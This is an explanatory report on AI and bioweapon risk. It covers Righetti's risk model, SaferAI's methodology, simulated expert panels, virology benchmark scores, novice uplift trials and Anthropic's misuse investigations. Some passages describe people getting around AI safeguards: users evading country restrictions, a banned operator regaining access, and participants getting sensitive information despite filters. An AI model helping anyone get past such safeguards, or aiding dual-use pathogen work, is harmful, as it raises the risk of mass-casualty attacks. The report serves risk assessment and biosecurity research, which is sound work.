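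The top of that range is fifty times the bottom, and all of that spread comes from Gryphon's original estimate. The doubling and the quadrupling are also rough assumptions, but each is a single number with no range, so the real uncertainty must be wider than this range.

Righetti's 2025 model, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, uses ranges for its inputs. It covers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation, and it defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

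$$\text{deaths per year}=A\times L\times O\times R\times E\times D$$

- $A$ is the number of people of a given type.
- $L$ is the share of them who could do the laboratory work.
- $O$ is the share who could also manage the rest of the operation without someone stopping them.
- $R$ is the share who would try in a given year.
- $E$ is the chance that an attack starts an epidemic.
- $D$ is the number of deaths if it does.

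Righetti makes separate estimates for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else, then adds them together. The evidence comes from past bioterrorism cases, interviews, a forecasting survey and reference classes (sets of comparable events), such as natural epidemics for the death toll. It is strongest for the size of each group and the severity of epidemics, and weakest for how many capable people would try to cause one and whether the pathogen would spread.

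Forecasters combine the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats the process 100,000 times, which produces a distribution of answers. The range of the middle 90% shows how uncertain the estimate is, given the input ranges.

Righetti then changes some of the inputs to represent more capable AI. In the main scenario, a controlled trial shows that the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza is 10 percentage points higher with AI. Expert judges also rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory, and there are no new safeguards. Righetti assumes that people without a biology PhD become twice as likely to attempt an attack, since a better chance of success might attract some of them.

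Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own figures. The table gives the central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without the new abilities | With the new abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
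| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Over ten years, Righetti's central estimates amount to about a 1.5% chance of an epidemic without the new abilities and nearly 10% with them.

The increase from the new abilities is less uncertain than the large overlap between the ranges suggests, because the two columns share most of their unknowns. For instance, if capable people are more willing to attack than Righetti thinks, both estimates are too low. The increase still depends on what Righetti assumes AI would do to ability and motivation.

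Those two inputs also magnify each other's effect. If about 10% of science graduates could do the laboratory work and nothing else changed, the model would give fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If instead one graduate in a million were willing to try, it would give fewer than 33,000. With both changes, it would give more than 100,000. Tests of AI models can measure ability fairly directly but barely measure willingness.

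Multiplication can also turn small biases into large ones. If each of six inputs is 50% too high, the product is more than eleven times the correct value, since $1.5^6\approx 11.4$. When some inputs are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel. This is less likely when one person chooses all the inputs, because someone who is generally pessimistic about terrorism will probably lean the same way each time. The outside reviewers were a sensible check on this bias.

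### What 12,000 deaths a year means

In the main scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. This doesn't mean that 12,000 more people would die every year. In nearly every year nobody would die in such an epidemic, and in a rare year a great many people would. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability, with the unrounded figure of 1.05% for the AI scenario, gives the implied toll of one epidemic:

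$$\frac{12{,}000}{0.0105-0.0015}\approx 1.3\text{ million}.$$

Righetti's stated input for the death toll is about 2.5 million, nearly twice as high. The figures probably differ because the published death figures are medians of the simulated results. A few simulations produce enormous epidemics, which raise the average a great deal but barely move the median.

This matters for decisions because "expected deaths" normally means the average. If the simulated results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a standard curve with a long upper tail, the published ranges imply that the average is about four times the median. On that rough calculation, the new abilities would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000, so the headline figure may be too low even if every input is right.

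The specialist reviewers' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The two medians probably came from different specialists, so they don't describe any one person's view. This is a more likely explanation than AI-assisted epidemics being much milder, since there is no obvious reason they would be.

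The individual reviews varied widely. On some inputs, two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap, so at least one of them was badly overconfident or very unlucky. Reviewers were also less certain about harm than about ability. Their typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

### Two estimates that share their sources

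The survey and the model produced similar results, but they are not independent. Righetti is a co-author of the survey by Williams and colleagues, and the model uses data from it. The institute recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed the model because they had given high-quality answers in that survey. All 11 reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own figures. Righetti acknowledges that this gave them more information but risked anchoring them to the author's views.

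The studies also estimate different events. The survey covered any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, while the model includes epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths but only those caused by very small groups. Including states and larger organisations would raise the model's total, and Righetti suggests treating it as closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI. The similarity of the two figures makes a large arithmetic error in either study somewhat less likely, but it is weak evidence that either figure is close to the truth.

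### A general method

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to make this kind of modelling more systematic. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps intended for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control alike:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and method.
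2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
3. Estimate the risk with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI's ability, such as scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how different scores would change each part of the model.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Linking risk to test scores is the most useful addition. Once experts have estimated the effect of a range of scores, the modellers can update the risk for a new AI model by testing it, without assembling another panel. They could then say, for example, that a score above 70% means an expected $1 billion of damage a year. But an error in the experts' original estimates would carry over to the risk estimate for every later AI model.

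Murray and colleagues developed the method mainly on cyberattacks, for which there is much more evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a cybersecurity panel can consult decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws. There is no such record for sophisticated modern biological attacks, whose base rate is "effectively zero". Biology experts must reason about attacks that have never happened, so the paper recommends training them in calibration, which means matching their stated probabilities to how often events actually occur.

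Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is very loose. Suppose fifty comparable years have passed without an attack that caused an epidemic. If the risk had been 6% a year, the chance of this would still have been about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore cannot rule out an annual risk below about 6%, which is 40 times Righetti's estimate of the risk without the new AI abilities.

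Qualified people are also scarce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that a panel needs people who can relate test scores to real biological work, bioweapons specialists who can judge whether an attack is realistic, and people who know how well defences work. By comparison, a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

### Language models as experts

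Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues explore using language models to make some of the estimates, after checking the models against human answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a detailed version of this idea. It builds on the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's numbers and arguments, and then revise their answers. Three rounds with human experts usually take three to four months.

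In the automated version, a language model plays several experts with different backgrounds. Each simulated expert receives the same evidence and gives an estimate with written reasons. Another instance of the model summarises the disagreements, and the simulated experts revise their estimates. The program then combines the final estimates.

Nobody knows the true probability of a biological attack, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested such a panel on quantities they could check. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, the average error was about five percentage points. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the names of the agents and the tests, so the estimates did depend on relevant information. But the panels were overconfident. The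 true answer fell inside their stated ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The researchers also repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most questions and differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain. None of the tests involved biology, but a model of bioterrorism depends heavily on an open-ended count, the number of people who would attempt an attack.

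There is a further reason to doubt that five simulated experts are worth five human ones. They come from the same language model and so probably make many of the same mistakes. If each estimate has an error of typical size $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ estimates has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

Averaging five estimates reduces the typical error by about 55% if the errors are independent, but by only about 8% if their correlation is 0.8. With the correlated errors, adding a thousand more simulated experts would hardly help. Human specialists share errors too, since they read the same papers and go to the same workshops, but they have at least had different careers.

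Simulated panels may be more useful for finding bad questions. In a study of ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz traced a consistent gap between the human and simulated panels to an ambiguously worded question. They reworded it, ran the simulated panel again and got consistent estimates. Reconvening human experts to do the same would have taken far more time and money. A researcher could use a simulated panel to fix a questionnaire before giving it to the few people who know about biological weapons.

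### Why estimate at all?

Some specialists think the evidence is too weak to support these numbers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded in 2024 that studies of AI and biological risk were "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in other ways. The methods are also unsettled. Jackson and colleagues observe that the European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that researchers have not agreed on a definition.

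Righetti replies that people will have to make important decisions about AI while much of this uncertainty remains. A company that releases an AI model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it has written down a probability. A simple risk model at least lets critics see which assumptions to dispute. Someone who thinks Righetti overestimates the number of willing attackers can change that input and see how much the estimate changes, which is much harder to do with a statement that the risk is "significant".

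Murray and colleagues add that people can learn from a numerical forecast when it turns out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, the modelers know they need to revise it. This argument works well for cyberattacks, which happen every day, but badly for epidemics, which are too rare to show whether the right figure was 0.15% or 1%.

How precise an estimate of harm needs to be depends on the cost of the safeguard being considered. Righetti values the harm that the new AI abilities would add at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. If a safeguard cost $1 billion a year and removed a tenth of that harm, it would prevent $10 billion of harm on the central estimate and break even at the bottom of the range. A government could approve it without settling the argument about the inputs. If the same safeguard cost $20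 billion a year, it would cost more than the harm it prevented on the central estimate, but far less at the top of the range. The decision would then depend on how many people would attempt an attack and whether the pathogen would spread, the two inputs for which Righetti has the least evidence.

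## How much do AI models help people do biological work in tests?

The share of people who could do the laboratory work is one of the few inputs to Righetti's model that researchers can measure directly. Tests range from cheap ones that put questions to a model, without a user, to expensive ones in which novices work in a laboratory for weeks, some with AI and some without. AI answers questions extremely well and helps novices a great deal with tasks at a computer, but it has so far made little measurable difference to their laboratory work.

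### Question tests

The best-known question-based test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Williams and colleagues based one of their survey's scenarios on this troubleshooting test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote the test's 322 questions to cover practical virology, including know-how that people usually pick up in the lab. The questions leave out openly hazardous material.

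Each question has four to ten statements, and a model or person must select all the correct ones and no others to get credit. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert score of 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

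A score of 22.2% sounds worse than it is. Suppose a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability $q$. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

$$q^6.$$

A score of 22.2% then means judging about 78% of the statements correctly, and a score of 57.8%, the highest that SecureBio had seen by September 2026, means judging about 91% correctly. The model is still clearly better, but the experts are not as weak as they look from the raw scores.

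In early 2025, the leading model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took SecureBio's virology test. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the record score, 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, excluding any questions that the model refused to answer. Scores rose less steadily on SecureBio's other tests. On one about very rare expert knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6%, down from 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

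Models that anyone can download score almost as well as those hosted by their developers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 downloadable models on the 107 questions in VCT's second version that need no images. The best scored 56.4% and Reflection's Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts. A developer can add filters to a model it hosts, or withdraw it, but can't do either to a copy on someone else's computer.

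Question-based tests soon stop being useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice tests in early 2023, then passed them and approached perfect scores. VCT was an exception at the time. Scientists with PhDs wrote the questions for OpenAI's troubleshooting test from 52 protocols that aren't available online, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% excluding the questions it refused, compared with 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI thinks this test may also be near its limit and is considering retiring it.

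Models do much worse when nobody has published the answer. OpenAI also gave Astra four tests that involve predicting the results of biological experiments, three of them based on unpublished data. Astra missed the company's provisional threshold on all four. These misses are weak evidence, because OpenAI found the new thresholds difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's lack of progress on two of the tests is more informative. It knows more virology than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored about the same on those two tests.

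### Novices at a computer

A high score on a question test shows that a model can answer the questions correctly. To get useful help from the model, a novice also has to ask the right questions and notice wrong answers, and researchers can only test that with people.

Before releasing its model Beam, Reflection AI ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for dangerous laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. An expert graded the plans, but nobody carried them out. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

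Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial can't establish this, because it had no group working without AI. It does show that the typical participant scored zero even with a strong model, but if the worry is a few dangerous people, the participant who scored 56 matters more. Three of the 20 participants scored above zero. With a sample this small, the true share of people who would do so could plausibly be between 3% and 38%.

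Zhang and colleagues provide much better evidence, because they compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten had no science background and spent two months on written questions, switching between AI and the internet alone from one task to the next. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, could program, and typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. People with AI could choose from several leading models of mid-2025 and check one model's answers against another's.

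AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Starting from 5%, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 4.16\approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1+0.22}\approx 0.18.$$

Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The same odds ratio would raise an accuracy of 50% only to 81%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

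On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than the experts' score. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. On the third, a test of general molecular biology, they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%. These results don't mean that AI turned novices into experts, because the experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question, and the novices often did worse than the AI would have done alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice the score of novices with AI.

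The advantage disappeared on one long virology task, where people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Everyone in this task had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this changed the task from finding the right source to understanding it, and that AI had mostly been helping with the search. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that uplift depends on what the comparison group has, and that novices with a good document may gain less from AI than novices with a search engine.

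Only ten people answered the written questions. They answered many, so the average for those ten is fairly precise, but they may not be representative of novices in general. Some participants had also tested language models before, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. According to the paper's summary, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The main text says instead that this share of the AI users gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker finding because people don't always mention the obstacles they meet.

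### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a wet lab. They attempted a common three-day task that the researchers had chosen partly for its safety. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

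Three of the five people with AI completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without. A final laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for only three people with AI and two without.

If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour would still occur about 26% of the time. With one success in the internet group, all five people in the AI group would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could detect only a very large effect. Study staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

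Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and argue that watching what people do with AI is as valuable as counting successes. Watching participants revealed two problems that a count would have missed. In early sessions, participants used a version of ChatGPT that could process video of their equipment, and its instructions frequently included pressing a red button that did not exist. The o1 model's written answers seemed to solve this, but some were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down.

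The strongest evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half were studying or had studied a biological science. Participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

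Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. The people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. The researchers had announced in advance that the main outcome would be the share of participants who completed three core tasks.

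| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| One core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

A p-value here is the probability that the AI group would show an advantage at least this large if AI made no difference. The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence.

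### What the trial could detect

The main result was that four of 77 people with AI finished all three tasks, compared with five of 76 without it. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The difference is not statistically significant, but that is not evidence that AI has no effect.

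The trial's result was uncertain mainly because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected 27% in the AI group. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

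If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation gives the trial size needed for an 80% chance of detecting AI's effect. A trial needs about 320 people in each group if AI doubles the success rate, about 100 if it triples it, and about 32 if it raises it fivefold. Active Site's trial had about 76 people in each group, so it was too small to detect a doubling reliably but easily large enough to detect a fivefold increase.

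The trial is therefore more informative than its wide interval suggests. On a rough calculation, the mid-2025 models raised the success rate of Active Site's novices by at most about seven percentage points, and the rate with AI was probably no higher than 13%. Even a seven-point gain would be smaller than the one in the main scenario of Righetti's model, where more capable AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can do a related but different piece of work.

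Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had announced in advance.

They also divided the tasks into smaller steps and found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who has reached a late step has also got through the earlier ones. A few persistent people can therefore put their group ahead at many steps in a row.

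The clearest benefit was on one core task, which people with AI completed about six days sooner. Their success rate was also higher, but the difference was statistically significant only among people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks individually, not counting a preliminary one. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the four results would still be statistically significant almost a fifth of the time.

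Together, the results suggest a modest benefit. A large one is unlikely, at least for people like these using these models for eight weeks. The trial provided a laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, which made success easier than it would be for someone working alone. But participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions, and they had ordinary chatbots rather than specialised biological tools, which made success harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

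### Why results differ between screen and bench

Test questions are written for people who already understand the subject. A VCT question describes the problem in technical language and includes the details that matter. A novice in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details are relevant and describe them to the model. In Active Site's AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image. Participants who used AI more did no better on the task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

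Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI. Wrong answers matter more in a laboratory than in a question test, because acting on one can waste several days. On one of Active Site's tasks, the models often gave incorrect technical details. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without AI but were no more likely to request the right ones.

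Biological work also takes some physical skill, which is hard to teach through text. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

An invented example shows how a few physical steps can limit the benefit of very good advice. Suppose a job has ten steps. A novice has a 90% chance of getting through each of seven steps that depend mainly on knowledge, and a 50% chance at each of three that depend on skilled hands. The chance of finishing is

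$$0.9^7\times 0.5^3\approx 0.06.$$

If AI makes the seven knowledge steps certain to succeed, the chance of completing all ten steps only doubles, to 12.5%. If better video guidance then raises the chance of success on each of the three physical steps from 50% to 80%, the overall chance rises to 51%. Success in the lab therefore may not rise smoothly with test scores. A model could improve enormously on knowledge tests with little effect on lab work, and then a fairly modest improvement in showing people what to do could make a big difference.

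AI models can do biological work that succeeds in the laboratory when someone competent carries out the physical steps. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that 35.1% of Mythos Preview's protein designs succeeded when the model worked on each target separately. The model needed little human involvement beyond the first prompt. Across a set of 15 targets, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, each succeeded more than 20% of the time, though success rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Anthropic expects better results when expert protein designers guide the model.

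General-purpose models are also getting better at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models had overtaken PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting. It also found that models with search tools and the ability to run code could increasingly automate parts of the planning.

Trials with novices may miss the people who gain most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows. Specialists at SecureBio who worked with GPT-5.6 Sol thought it gave meaningful help even to experts, although it still needed a person's judgement. This was their own assessment, not a controlled comparison, so it is much weaker evidence than Active Site's trial. But experts can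 spot wrong answers and already have the hand skills, and weakness in both held the novices back.

### How quickly a trial goes out of date

Active Site's eight-week trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only partway through, so the AI being tested changed during the trial. The results came out in February 2026. By September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and readers have to guess how much AI models' help to novices has changed since the trial.

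SecureBio can track progress by running VCT on each new model, and OpenAI's best score rose by almost six percentage points between April and September 2026. That increase might mean very little for laboratory work, because models were already beating most experts on VCT when Active Site's novices were struggling. After learning the results of Active Site's trial, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected only a small improvement if someone repeated it in 2026, with a median forecast of 7% for the AI group.

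The other parts of the trial should stay useful for longer. Newer models don't change how hard the tasks are for people with only the internet, so 6.6% remains a useful estimate of novices' success rate without AI. Researchers still couldn't test a new AI group and compare it with the old internet group, because the new participants might be more capable or more used to AI. With success rates this low, even a small difference in who was recruited could be mistaken for an effect of the model.

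Romero-Severson and colleagues think that running a laboratory trial for every new model is impossible, because each trial can take months to plan and run. They propose running one or more very large trials to find out where AI helps people and where it fails them. Researchers could then recreate those moments in video, audio and text and test each new model on them within days. Such a test would at least measure the things that held real novices back. Researchers would still need to check it against another laboratory trial from time to time, because a model that can identify every button on a machine may still confuse the person using the machine in other ways.

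## Do these tests show that an attack is more likely?

A well-run trial can show that AI helps people with biological work. Whether that help makes attacks more likely depends on what has stopped would-be attackers until now, and specialists disagree about that. Models that outscore virologists greatly increase the risk if attackers mostly lacked knowledge, but they may change little if something else was missing.

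### The practical objection

Sceptics think biological attacks are limited mainly by a lack of hands-on skill, materials, capable organisations and, above all, people who want to attack. An AI model supplies mostly knowledge, so even one with a perfect score on a virology test would leave most of these limits in place.

Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, describes a very strong version of this view, in which designing a virus is so hard that AI adds nothing to what the best human scientists can do, and even a state would need more top expertise than it could feasibly gather to produce one. Kaelber counts Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, two AI experts who have experience designing synthetic viruses, among the biologists who are too dismissive of the risk. Kaelber is a critic of this view, and the people who hold it might well state it less absolutely.

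Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, partly agrees, saying that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. But Kaelber says that the tools can't invent a virus from nothing, and that nobody can manufacture one without access to the biological supply chain. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina takes a similar position in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She thinks physical laboratory work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, but leaves open how much of the barrier is a lack of knowledge.

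History gives the sceptics some support. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a willingness to kill, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme produced such weapons, but it employed thousands of researchers. The contrast suggests that money and a few trained scientists are not enough to produce a biological weapon.

But Aum failed long before chatbots existed. Its failure is a reason to worry about AI if its scientists made mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser would have caught. An adviser would have helped less if haste and bad management ruined the project. There are also very few such groups to learn from. Even if five groups had each had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about one time in twenty.

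Sceptics also point to existing controls. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider current measures adequate, though it also describes them as an imperfect game of cat and mouse. The specialists Williams and colleagues surveyed were also hopeful about controls, but they were judging much tougher rules than those in force at the time.

### Can a model teach practical skill?

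Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a sufficiently advanced model could separate reliable instructions from misleading ones, explain the know-how that experts rarely write down, and, unlike a website, help with problems as they come up, such as a failed experiment.

Anthropic's best evidence for this came from planning exercises. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts scored the plans written with Claude 4 models much higher and found far fewer critical failures in them. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, had found no significant difference. So the models had become much better at helping people plan, but the sceptics' objection concerns the steps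 after planning.

Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. Claude made no visible difference to the results. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, and Anthropic suggested that unwritten practical skill might be less of a bottleneck than many people believe.

That finding would not support either side much. If novices manage without AI, the skill barrier is low, but AI also has little to add. The finding has not held up on harder work, since few of the novices in Active Site's later trial finished the core tasks, with or without AI. The sceptics have the better evidence on this point for now, although it comes from tests of models that are more than a year old.

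### Falling costs and rare disasters

Anthropic's researchers also argue that the other barriers are getting lower. Cheaper supplies and standardised equipment have made materials less of an obstacle. This would raise the risk even without AI, but it also makes any help from AI more dangerous.

Suppose AI gives 100 ill-intentioned people the knowledge they lacked. AI has then added five capable attackers if 5% of them can also get the materials they need, and twenty if falling costs raise that share to 20%. Tighter checks by suppliers lower the number. Someone who doubts that AI makes an attack more likely because materials are controlled therefore has a strong reason to support better screening. A forecast of AI risk that ignores the supply chain omits a factor that could matter as much as the next model.

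Their remaining argument is that a contagious weapon could do harm far beyond its original target, so even a small chance of success deserves attention. Anthropic places the whole subject among low-probability, high-impact risks and admits that its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

The severity of a possible attack is a good reason to prepare for one, but it isn't evidence that attacks have become more likely. The worst outcomes may also be harder to cause than people assume. Jetelina notes that viruses are typically either very lethal or very contagious, and that this trade-off is hard to get around. But it is only a tendency, since smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still spread around the world.

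### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Until recently, people had this argument with almost no public evidence of what anyone was doing with AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases the company investigated, as part of a wider review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

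Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins or venoms. The users were working scientists, and most of the projects had ties to a state or a military institute. All of the users had got around the rules that bar people in certain countries from using Claude. None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

Claude's contribution varied widely. In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked the requests that had first raised concern. In another, they limited the researcher to weaker models, and Anthropic judged Claude's help to be limited and mostly clerical. In a third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters mostly did not hinder the work on toxins and venoms, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds.

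News headlines that Anthropic "blocked" these efforts overstate its success. The company banned the accounts, but in most cases Claude had already helped, and one banned operator regained access within days.

Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Research of this type can lead to a treatment or to a weapon, and the early steps often look the same. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher as saying that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Anthropic was most suspicious of a project that a military institute was to carry out. Even about that project, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times*, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

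The scientists themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic points out that most of Biopreparat's researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If an employer has hidden the purpose from a user, even a careful reading of the user's messages can't reveal it.

Anthropic took the cases as evidence of significant dual-use research by people with links to hostile states, who routinely evade its restrictions. It did not take them as evidence "of the imminence" of a biological threat aided by Claude.

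### How outsiders read the cases

Several outside specialists went further. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defence programmes, told the *New York Times* that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the cases as real-world support for the concern that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Jetelina is more doubtful about what AI can achieve, but introduced the cases as examples of people trying to do harm.

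The published facts don't establish any of this. One of the projects explicitly aimed to develop painkillers and antidepressants. The scientists' secrecy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, whatever they are working on.

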